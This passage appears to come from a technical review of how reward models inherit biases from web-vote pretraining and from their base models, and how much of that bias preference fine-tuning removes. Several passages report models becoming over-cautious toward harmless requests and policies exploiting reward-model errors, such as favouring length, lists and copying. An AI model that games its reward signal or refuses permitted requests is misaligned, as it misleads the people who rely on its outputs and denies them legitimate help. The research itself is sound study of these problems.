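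The Bradley-Terry loss suggests a more specific reason. In the good/bad form, both members of a pair contain the same text and differ only in the label:

$$r(\text{good}, A) - r(\text{bad}, A)$$

Good/bad pretraining compares the scores of the same text under two labels, so a flat bonus for length would add the same amount to both scores and cancel out. The ranked form compares two different texts, so a length bonus helps the model whenever the longer one is more popular. With good/bad labels, the model can still learn that long texts go with the label "good", but this doesn't directly raise the score of an unlabeled long text. Good/bad pretraining should therefore put less of the forum's length bias into the score itself, though the layers below may still encode it. Askell and colleagues did not test this.

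The good/bad form contains twice as many pairs, so a single pass over it involves twice as much training, which could also explain part of the gap. The advantage shrank with more fine-tuning data, which is equally consistent with gradual unscrambling and with both models approaching the same ceiling.

### The test with 676 symbols

To isolate the effect of a conflicting ranking, Askell and colleagues replaced text with arbitrary symbols. The symbols were all 676 two-letter combinations of capital letters, and a random ordering of them served as the target ranking. Each training example compared two symbols, both repeated several times, and the higher-ranked one counted as better.

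They then made four altered versions of the target ranking by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. For a fifth set, they only labelled the top half of the ranking "good" and the bottom half "bad". They pretrained one reward model on each set, fine-tuned all five on the target ranking, and tracked accuracy on held-out pairs as the fine-tuning data increased. They also trained a sixth model on the target ranking without pretraining.

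Askell and colleagues give only the number of swaps. The other columns below are rough averages from elementary probability that show how far each disturbed ranking is from the target.

| Random swaps | Symbols involved in at least one swap | Pairs still in the target order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 98% |
| 40 | 11% | 93% |
| 160 | 38% | 77% |
| 640 | 85% | 55% |

The more disturbed the pretraining ranking was, the more fine-tuning data the model needed. Beyond some threshold, a pretrained model learned more slowly than one with no pretraining. The written account doesn't give the number of swaps at this threshold. The slower models had learned definite but wrong scores during pretraining and had to undo them. A lack of correct information doesn't explain the slowdown, because even the most disturbed ranking agrees with the target slightly more often than chance.

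The good/bad set supports the same reading. It gives the order only of pairs with one symbol from the good half and one from the bad half, which are about half of all pairs. A model that ordered those correctly and guessed the rest would be right on about 75 percent of all pairs, close to the 77 percent for 160 swaps. Yet Askell and colleagues found that good/bad pretraining worked about as well as pretraining on the "moderately" scrambled ranking, which had 40 swaps. Missing information seems to have hurt the model less than wrong information did.

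The experiment makes unscrambling plausible, but its errors differ from an early bias in real text. The symbols have no features in common, so the model has to correct each one's rank more or less separately. A length bias affects every text through one shared feature, so a modest number of pairs that contradict it could correct it everywhere. The experiment also measured how quickly models learned the new ranking, not whether any trace of the old one remained afterward.

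### Traces of the early data

Askell and colleagues ran two smaller comparisons that bear more directly on what models retain from early data. In one, they replaced the less popular Reddit comment in each pair with text written by a language model, so the better text was always the human-written one. Pretraining on these pairs transferred significantly better to HellaSwag, and somewhat better to summaries, than pretraining on ordinary Reddit pairs. Neither version did consistently better on the ethics datasets, which contain only human-written text. Askell and colleagues suggest that the advantage arose because HellaSwag and the summaries contain machine-written text.

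The way the early pairs were made therefore affected what the models learned from them, and the effect was still visible after fine-tuning. This could easily be harmful elsewhere, since a reward model that has learned to give lower scores to machine-written text could penalize good answers for sounding like a chatbot. Nobody measured whether that happened here.

The other comparison suggests that the choice of forum matters less. Askell and colleagues pretrained one model on Reddit and another on Stack Exchange, fine-tuned both on the same summaries and combined the two. The combination was only about half a percent more accurate. If the forums had left very different errors in the models, combining the models should have cancelled more of those errors. This is weak evidence, though, because combining models cannot cancel a bias that both forums share, and they may well share a preference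 for length.

### Pretraining on preferences alone

All the gains above came from a combined loss. While the model learned from web votes, it also practised predicting the words of the better text:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda L_{\text{preference}} + \mu L_{\text{language}}$$

Askell and colleagues set both weights to 1, then removed each part in turn. To keep the comparison fair, they fine-tuned with the combined loss in every case.

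| Early-stage loss | Effect on later fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Preference and language | Consistent improvement |
| Language only | About the same as no early stage |
| Preference only | Some help with very little data, then worse than no early stage |

The last row is the most relevant to whether biases survive. A model first trained only on web votes started ahead of the control, then fell behind it as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. Over that range of data sizes, fine-tuning did not remove the harm from the early stage. Askell and colleagues saw similar results for their other pretraining and fine-tuning datasets.

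They hypothesize that preference training alone tends to pick up "trivial" features, such as a text's length or how often certain words occur, while predicting the text forces the model to keep richer features of language. If so, a surface bias persisted into the final model. But they didn't measure length reliance at either stage, and there are other possible explanations. For example, preference-only training might have damaged the model's general grasp of language, which would slow later learning even without any length bias. Scoring pairs of equal length before and after fine-tuning would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

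### Length reliance during web-vote training

Wang and colleagues later trained reward models on web votes with more data and stronger base models. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy was 84 percent after training on Stack Exchange, 77 percent after Reddit and 69 percent after Quora, so they used only Stack Exchange for the main runs. They say their approach is the binary one from 2021, but the method they describe trains directly on pairs ranked by votes, which transferred worse in the earlier study.

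Longer answers on Stack Exchange tend to get slightly more votes. Wang and colleagues regard this as natural, since a longer answer often reflects more effort, so length is partly a legitimate clue. To see how heavily the models relied on length, they split their validation pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer had won the vote. Very early in training, accuracy was 82 percent when the longer answer had won and only 57 percent when the shorter one had. As training went on, the first figure stayed roughly level while the second rose steadily.

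They also calculated the phi coefficient, a measure of correlation between two yes-or-no variables, between the model's choices and length. If the two answers come in random order, it reduces to

$$\phi = 2a - 1$$

where $a$ is the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer answer. Suppose the longer answer wins 55 percent of the votes (an invented figure). The correlation between votes and length is then 0.10. A model with the early accuracies of 82 and 57 percent would pick the longer answer in about 64 percent of pairs, for a correlation of 0.29. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. The models' choices followed length more closely than the votes did, and the difference tended to shrink with more data and larger models.

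They call this over-reliance, and it is a real problem for a reward model, but it may still be a reasonable way to predict the votes. If a model could use only the lengths of two answers, it would predict the votes best by always picking the longer one, so its choices would have a correlation of 1 with length. This over-reliance fades as the model learns better predictors, even though the votes still favour length.

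Wang and colleagues also had the reward models choose the best of 256 answers from a chatbot. The chosen answers became shorter as web-vote training continued, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model. The effect on benchmark scores depended on the judge. On Arena Hard, whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, scores kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose scores rise with length unless corrected for it, the larger model peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

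These results show that more data of the same kind can reduce an early bias, provided the data include enough pairs in which the shorter answer wins. But they all come from the web-vote stage, so they don't show how human preference tuning affects any remaining length bias.

### What remains after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned models with and without the web-vote stage on three preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. They call all three human preference data, although GPT-4 labeled the middle one, UltraFeedback. The table gives the percent accuracy of the fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models, first for those without the web-vote stage, then for those with it. The scores include a correction for length and formatting.

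| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Users' choices (Chatbot Arena) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Well-written but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

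After later training on 7,000 pairs, the web-vote stage adds about seven points in mathematics and eight in programming. After 800,000 pairs, it still adds nearly four points in mathematics but almost nothing in programming. Some of the early stage's influence therefore survives later training, and how much survives depends on the ability. Differences of less than a point could easily be noise.

The decline from left to right is consistent with fine-tuning washing out the effects of web votes. But the two models could also converge without any forgetting, because a large dataset can teach the control model the same things that web votes taught the other one. The three datasets differ in content and labelling as well as size, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

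The evidence of forgetting is clearer on two tests of flawed answers, OffsetBias and the chat part of RM-Bench. Straight after web-vote training, accuracy on both was around 90 percent. After fine-tuning, the 72-billion-parameter model scored between 79 and 85 percent on the RM-Bench test, about the same as models that were never trained on the votes. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupts simple features more easily, so performance moves toward what the fine-tuning data alone would produce. If an unwanted preference depends on equally simple features, later training may erase it just as easily.

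The surviving influence of web votes also extended to a chatbot trained with the reward model. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Qwen's internal preference data, one of them after initial training on web votes, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot trained with the web-vote model scored higher on all eight benchmarks, including 64.5 against 56.6 on an internal coding test and 78.1 against 73.5 on creative writing.

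### An indirect trace of style bias

The *WorldPM* results also contain an indirect measure of one named bias after fine-tuning, although Wang and colleagues did not use them this way. They report most accuracies twice, once as they stand and once with a style correction that fits the test's labels as well as possible:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta Z$$

Here $D$ is the reward model's score gap between two answers, and $Z$ contains their differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, a negative weight on length in $\beta$ can offset this. The points gained from the correction therefore roughly indicate how much style distorts the model's scores on that test.

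The table below gives this gain for the "chat-hard" part of RewardBench, where the worse answers have subtle flaws designed to mislead a reward model.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, no web votes | 7B, web votes first | 72B, no web votes | 72B, web votes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | 18.8 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| 100,000 pairs | 16.0 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| 800,000 pairs | 15.5 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 9.2 |

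After fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs, style misled models first trained on web votes only about half as much as models without that stage. Here the early stage seems to have made the models more resistant to style, but later training appears to reduce that resistance. The benefit shrinks with larger fine-tuning datasets, and for the 72-billion-parameter model it has almost disappeared after 800,000 pairs.

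Results on other tests were mixed. On the RM-Bench chat test, the 7-billion web-vote model still had an advantage after 800,000 pairs, when the correction raised its score by 16 points, compared with 25 for the control. The 72-billion model showed no consistent advantage on that test, and after 7,000 pairs the web-vote version did worse than its control. The measure is also imperfect, because a fitted correction can exploit a link between style and correct answers in the test itself, and so can raise the score of a model with no style bias. Comparing models on the same test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

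A tendency toward caution may be another inherited bias. Late in web-vote training, the models increasingly favored cautious responses to requests that sound harmful but aren't, such as questions about weapons in a video game. Wang and colleagues suspect that this explains why web votes did not consistently help the 72-billion-parameter model on safety tests after fine-tuning. However, the differences in test scores were mostly about a point or less, and the researchers did not separately measure whether the caution persisted through fine-tuning.

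### The missing three-stage measurement

No published study appears to have measured the same named bias after each of web-vote pretraining, human preference tuning and AI feedback. Askell and colleagues stopped after two stages and guessed at the biases involved. Wang and colleagues carefully measured how much their models relied on length in the web-vote stage, but after fine-tuning they reported accuracy, from which the effect of style can only be estimated.

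Newer designs make such a study harder to find among routine results. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and use training data, Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 on a mix of its own human comparisons, Stanford's Reddit pairs, Stack Exchange data and other public sets, so forum votes had no separate stage. Other developers keep an early stage but don't use votes in it. *GRAM* (2025) first trains a model, without preference labels, to write two different responses to each prompt, then teaches it which response people prefer. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a pretrained reward model that its developers fine-tuned on 150,000 human rankings of three answers each. Leaving out votes removes voters' biases, but not the biases that a reward model inherits from its base model.

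## Experiments that give different base models the same preference data

To see what a reward model inherits from its base model, researchers can train two base models on the same preference pairs with the same settings. The labels alone can't explain a systematic difference between the two models' scores, so the base models must contribute to it. Researchers also don't need to know how biased the labels are. In the one-line recursion from the theory section, both models move toward the same label bias $t$, so subtracting one model's bias from the other's cancels $t$.

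The most direct evidence comes from an Oxford-led group, which published a method for interpreting reward models in 2025 and the results of its controlled training runs in 2026.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten released reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then sorted the tokens by score. This is feasible because vocabularies are small enough to score in full, with about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. The method, which they call exhaustive token search, finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling answers from a chatbot could miss.

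One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the Llama model scored "freedom" highest. The answers the Gemma model scored lowest were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

Christian and colleagues later reported that base model alone accounted for 27 percent of the variance in how similar the ten rankings were. In the 2025 analysis, however, the effect of base model became weak (p < 0.10) when the regression also included each model's place on the RewardBench leaderboard. The top three models on the leaderboard were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so leaderboard position and base model overlap, and ten models are too few to separate their effects.

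### Agency and communion

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary that psychologists had already compiled and validated, so that their measure didn't depend on reading lists of words and spotting a theme. The dictionary covers agency (pursuing one's own goals) and communion (forming and keeping relationships), two categories psychologists often use to sort human concerns. It lists "freedom", "success" and "ability" as agency words, and "love", "family" and "friendship" as communion words.

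They scored nouns from this dictionary with ten released reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the median rank of each group of words. On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

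The Gemma and Llama models differ in degree, since both had more communion words than agency words, on average, among the ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The negative questions helped check whether the models gave communion words high scores in any context. A model that did this would also rank those words high as answers to "the worst thing ever". Instead, the Gemma models reversed their ranking and put agency words higher, which suggests that the scores reflect something like a value, and not just a general bias toward certain words.

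A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, did less well on the same check. On positive questions, the Llama models favoured words for authority and fairness, while the Gemma models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between base models was in the same direction whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, so those results may reflect the words themselves more than moral values.

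Comparing released models can't show where the difference comes from, because their developers used different data and methods. Size could also explain it, since three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion.

### Looking for the gap in the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already be visible in the base models. Christian and colleagues asked Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) the same questions and recorded the log-probability each assigned to the 82 dictionary nouns in both vocabularies. The same pattern, including the reversal on negative questions, appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the purely pretrained ones, which had not yet been trained on preferences.

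They also compared the two language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. The formula for a KL-regularised policy gives the trained model from a starting model and a reward. Rearranging it gives the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. This is an implicit reward model, and exhaustive token search works on it too. The trouble is that the raw ratio is largest for junk. If one model gives a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other $10^{-8}$, the ratio is ten thousand, though neither would ever write it. They therefore weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

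$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

On this measure, a word with a probability of 5 percent in one model and 50 percent in the other scores 0.63, and the junk token scores almost zero.

To check that the measure could detect a known change, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words such as "respect", "duty" and "obedience". When the test prompts used the same chat format as the training, all ten words ranked in the measure's top ten. They then used it to compare the original Gemma with Llama. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" came first, scoring 0.50, and "Love" came second from last, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark.

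"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma and seven Llama models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The growth is hard to interpret because the score rises when models become more confident, even if the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same. For example, probabilities of 1 and 10 percent give a score of 0.13, while 5 and 50 percent give 0.63. The 21 pairings are also not independent, since models in one family probably share much of their training data.

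These results don't explain how the preference gets from word probabilities into reward scores, since the scoring layer is new. It is plausible that the layers below already represent which answers are likely, and that preference training can easily reuse this as a sign of which answers are good. There is some evidence for this in the 2025 study, in which most of the ten models tended to give common words higher scores, including on the question about the worst thing. On that question, eight of the ten still showed the effect after a correction for how positive each word was. Christian and colleagues read this as possible leakage from the pretrained model.

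### The controlled runs

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two small base models, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. They kept everything else identical, including the Bradley-Terry loss, the learning rate, two passes over the data, and rank-32 LoRA updates. The training data was either 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates and ran exhaustive token search on it.

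In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few as the models moved toward each other. Gemma's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "teachers", while Llama's rose for "marriages" and "families" and fell for "accuracy". The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training but remained at the end.

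The timing helps rule out some explanations. With 16 pairs per update, the gap levelled off after about 50,000 pairs, before the models had finished their first pass. They then trained on thousands of new pairs and made a full second pass, but the gap did not close. The scores also kept changing. Between the 4,000-update checkpoint and the end, about one in eight pairs of tokens swapped places in the Llama model's ranking. Many of those tokens are code fragments or pieces of words, but the model was clearly still learning something.

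The final checkpoints of all the runs suggest that more data helps:

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still present |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Mostly gone |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Still present |
| Gemma and Llama, regularised | Over 630,000 | Large |

Christian and colleagues conclude that roughly 100,000 pairs or more were needed to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama. This number is a rough guide at best. Every run made two passes over its data, so larger datasets also meant more updates, about 13,000 for the largest and 1,600 for the smallest. The levelling-off at 77,000 pairs suggests that extra updates on the same data would not have been enough, but a run that repeated a small dataset for as many updates as the largest one would test this properly. Each condition also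 appears as a single trained model, so it isn't clear how much the gap would vary between repeats of the same run.

Of the four outcomes from the first section, the Skywork run shows partial persistence, and the largest Gemma–Llama run comes close to washing out. Some preference datasets in current use have well under 100,000 pairs, and reward models trained on them could keep much of their base model's leaning.

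### Where more data did not close the gap

The first exception is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which Christian and colleagues trained in the same way in an exploratory extension. It leaned toward communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap from the other models did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened. The gap was still clear after training on more than 100,000 pairs of Unified Feedback.

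The gap between two base models can widen even if later training overwrites part of the early bias in both. The recursion's prediction that later training shrinks differences assumes that both models overwrite the same share of their old bias, and unrelated base models may not. In an invented example, Qwen starts with a communion bias of 0.8 and Llama with 0.2, and the labels have a bias of −0.2. If Llama overwrites half of its bias and Qwen only a tenth, Llama ends at 0 and Qwen at 0.70, so the gap grows from 0.60 to 0.70. The Qwen result could therefore mean that some base models are harder to correct than others, without any amplification of the early bias. A single exploratory run can't distinguish resistance to correction from amplification.

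The other exception is a pair of released models called Generalizable Reward Models. Their developers kept the base model's word-predicting layer alongside the scoring layer and trained the models to keep generating text well. The models were trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs and then on the Skywork data, but still showed a striking gap. Preserving the base model's ability to write may also preserve its leanings, much as a KL penalty does in a policy. This explanation is untested, because Christian and colleagues did not compare models trained on the same data with and without the text-generation training. The two models from the 2025 study that chose "love" and "freedom" also came from this series, so that well-known example of an inherited value may be unusually strong.

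### What the small models and short answers leave open

The controlled runs used models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters and trained them with LoRA, which may itself limit how far a model can move from its base. The released models show a similar gap at up to 27 billion parameters, but that comparison has the confounds described above. The obvious next experiment is a full fine-tuning run on a larger model.

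The use of one-word answers is a more basic limitation. Preference datasets consist mostly of full-length answers to practical requests, so few pairs would directly teach a model whether "love" is a better one-word reply than "freedom". In theory, an early preference survives longest where the new data hardly test it, which may explain why the gap is large here. A preference for long answers, which many pairs do test, could behave quite differently. In 2025, the group used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found qualitatively similar patterns. This is somewhat reassuring, but those answers are still far from ordinary chatbot replies.

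The method can also turn up odd answers. At the end of training, the Qwen reward model gave its highest score for the greatest thing ever to the token "ERCHANTABILITY", part of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licences. Averages over a whole dictionary are less sensitive to such outliers than lists of top answers.

Christian and colleagues inferred the effect on chatbots from the top-ranked words. They did not train policies with their reward models to test whether the policies showed the same difference.

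### When only the random seed differs

Gemma and Llama differ in training data, architecture and developer. An older experiment shows that a much smaller difference between base models is enough to affect the reward models fine-tuned from them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the initial weights and which sample of the same web corpus the model was trained on. For each task, they then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

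On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally good. The 3-billion-parameter models had an accuracy of 71.4 percent on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Differences appeared when the reward models had to pick the best of many answers from a policy. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same answer out of 16. Random picks would match 6 percent of the time.

| Task and model size | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
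|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 57% | 40% |
| Helpful answers, 220 million | 62% | 41% |
| Helpful answers, 3 billion | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with the same pretraining seed also made the same mistakes. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a single random summary. Other reward models with the same pretraining seed scored the pick 1.96 points higher, and those with different seeds only 1.68 points higher. Part of the apparent gain was specific to one pretraining run, and other reward models from that run mostly did not detect this.

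Averaging reward models helps less when they share a pretraining run, because averaging over fine-tuning seeds leaves that run's errors in place. When a single reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat the starting policy's summary 85.3 percent of the time, as judged by a larger T5 model. Averaging five models fine-tuned with different seeds from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90.0 percent.

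Averaging reward models from five separate pretraining runs did not remove every error. Eisenstein and colleagues found five undesirable behaviors that policies learned from the averaged reward model as well as from its members. About 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data were in a list format, but after reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, while policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. These shared errors could come from the preference data, the common web corpus or the architecture, and varying the seed can't show which.

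The models are small and old by current standards, but the result is still useful because the five base models had no intended differences, so their influence on the reward models came only from chance.

### The same question in policies

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on policies in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of two preference datasets, using either DPO or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tested all eight combinations at regular checkpoints.

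The test put the models in an awkward social situation. A friend has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the model chooses among eight replies, made up of four descriptions and their negations. Murthy and colleagues fitted the choices with a formula from research on human politeness:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

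The three terms stand for conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. Another number, $\phi$, describes that projected balance, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout, and Llama put more on appearances. The choice of dataset affected both models, and the human-labelled one led them to put more weight on kindness, but their profiles did not converge. Christian and colleagues say the gaps narrow without closing, as in their own reward models.

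The one exception was PPO, under which all four combinations of model and dataset moved to a $\phi$ of about 0.7. Under DPO, the Qwen models approached 1 while the Llama models stayed lower. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which could explain why they converged. That reward model was built on Llama 3 and trained partly on the same two datasets, so the Qwen-based policies may have picked up some of Llama's leanings from it.

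These results support the reward-model findings only indirectly. DPO and PPO normally keep a policy close to its starting model, which can preserve old biases, while ordinary Bradley-Terry reward-model training has no such constraint. Murthy and colleagues also first gave each model supervised training on the preferred answers, which may have reduced the differences between models before they were measured. No independent team appears to have repeated the controlled reward-model runs or published a challenge to them. Audits of released reward models have found related problems, but these audits do not hold the preference data fixed. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, for example, reports a bias toward model-specific styles.

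### Is it a bias or only a difference?

"Love" and "freedom" are both reasonable answers to a question with no right answer. If the preference data don't determine which is better, two reward models can score them differently even if both learned the data well. The gap does show that something other than the preference data affects the scores. This is a bias by the definition used here, since no developer meant to reward communion for being common in Gemma's predictions. But the gap can't show which model is further from what people want, or whether people all want the same thing.

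Whether the bias matters depends on its size in reward points, which the ranks in the 2026 study don't show. The 2025 score lists give a rough idea. The Llama-based model from the same-developer pair gave "freedom" 3.36 points and "love" 2.28, a difference of 1.08. Writing "love" in capitals raised its score by 0.97 points to 3.25, almost as large a difference as the one between the two values. Both effects could influence a policy, and the effect of capitals is plainly an error.

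*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to judge such gaps. It includes 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the margin between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose it gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.9. The order is correct, but the spread of 0.8 between the two right answers exceeds the 0.3 margin between "green" and "brown". With $\beta = 3$, that spread multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by 11, so the policy loses variety even though both answers are equally good. Of two 8-billion-parameter reward models from Skywork's second series, the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 81.2 on these questions and the one built on Qwen 3 scored 72.9.

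A difference like that may also reflect ability. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 base models of up to 10 billion parameters on the same small preference dataset, choosing the best learning rate for each. Within a size group, the best model scored up to 14 percent higher on RewardBench than Llama 3, the usual choice. A base model that understands mathematics better will make a reward model that scores mathematics better, and that is not a bias. Ability is unlikely to explain the agency and communion gap, though, because the reversal on negative questions indicates that both model families understood the questions.

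The same study shows that the earlier training stages of one base model matter too. Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models on successive versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and gave each the same preference data:

| Version of the base model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 72.9 |
| After Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 |
| After its DPO stage | 81.6 |
| After its final reinforcement learning stage | 80.2 |

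The reward model got worse when its base had been through more preference training and reinforcement learning. The largest drop was on reasoning, where the score fell from 85.8 to 78.5 over the last two stages. Later training on identical pairs did not erase these effects. However, the study measured accuracy rather than any particular bias, and it followed only one model through its stages.

Comparing base models also misses any bias they all share, because it produces no difference between them. In the 2025 study, reward models built on both Gemma and Llama gave very low scores to words naming minority groups, even as answers to a harmless question. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in rejected answers in the training data. Detecting such a bias requires an outside standard, such as human judgements or pairs of answers that differ only in the group they mention.

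The results with T5 seeds suggest that developers could try to cancel inherited biases by averaging reward models from several base families. However, Malik and colleagues found that a policy trained with PPO can perform significantly worse when its reward model comes from a different lineage. Using the same lineage for both therefore works best for performance, but the base model's bias can then enter the policy twice.

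## Experiments that vary the order and content of preference-training stages

Most experiments that vary the order or content of preference-training stages train policies, not scalar reward models. They are still relevant because a policy trained with DPO can also score answers. How far their findings apply to reward models depends on how that score is computed, and in one important case the loss functions imply that a reward model would behave differently from the policy.

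### How a policy doubles as a reward model

DPO uses the same pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary, or explicit, reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that the two differ only in how they compute the score. In place of a scoring layer, the implicit reward model uses the log ratio introduced earlier:

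$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer scores 0.3 when training has made it 20 times as probable and −0.3 when training has made it one-twentieth as probable.

In an explicit reward model, a change in one answer's score tends to spread to answers with a similar internal representation, which often means answers with a similar meaning. An implicit reward model's score depends more on the exact words. Razin and colleagues show that raising one answer's implicit reward can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models did worse on paraphrased and translated answers, but about as well or better on mathematics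 and code.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that implicit reward models fit their training data about as well as explicit ones but lost 3 percent in accuracy on average, and at most 7 percent, when the test data differed from the training data. The gap is larger in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences. The Tulu 3 DPO policy, an implicit reward model, ranked 55 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 68 and 70 percent for two explicit Skywork models. Those models had different training data, though, so the difference between implicit and explicit scoring explains at most part of the gap.

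A DPO experiment may therefore understate how widely both the original bias and a later correction would spread in an explicit reward model.

### Two objectives in both orders

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on one objective and then another, testing four pairs of objectives in both orders. After each stage, they measured the implicit reward margin between the better and worse answers, always using the original model as the reference. They also measured the percentage of answer pairs on which the trained model favoured the better answer more strongly than the original model did; 50 percent means no overall change.

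The table follows the objective that came first.

| Dataset and order | Margin after stage 1 → stage 2 | Accuracy after stage 1 → stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2: verbose, then coherent | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2: coherent, then verbose | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
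| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honest | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honest, then instruction-following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

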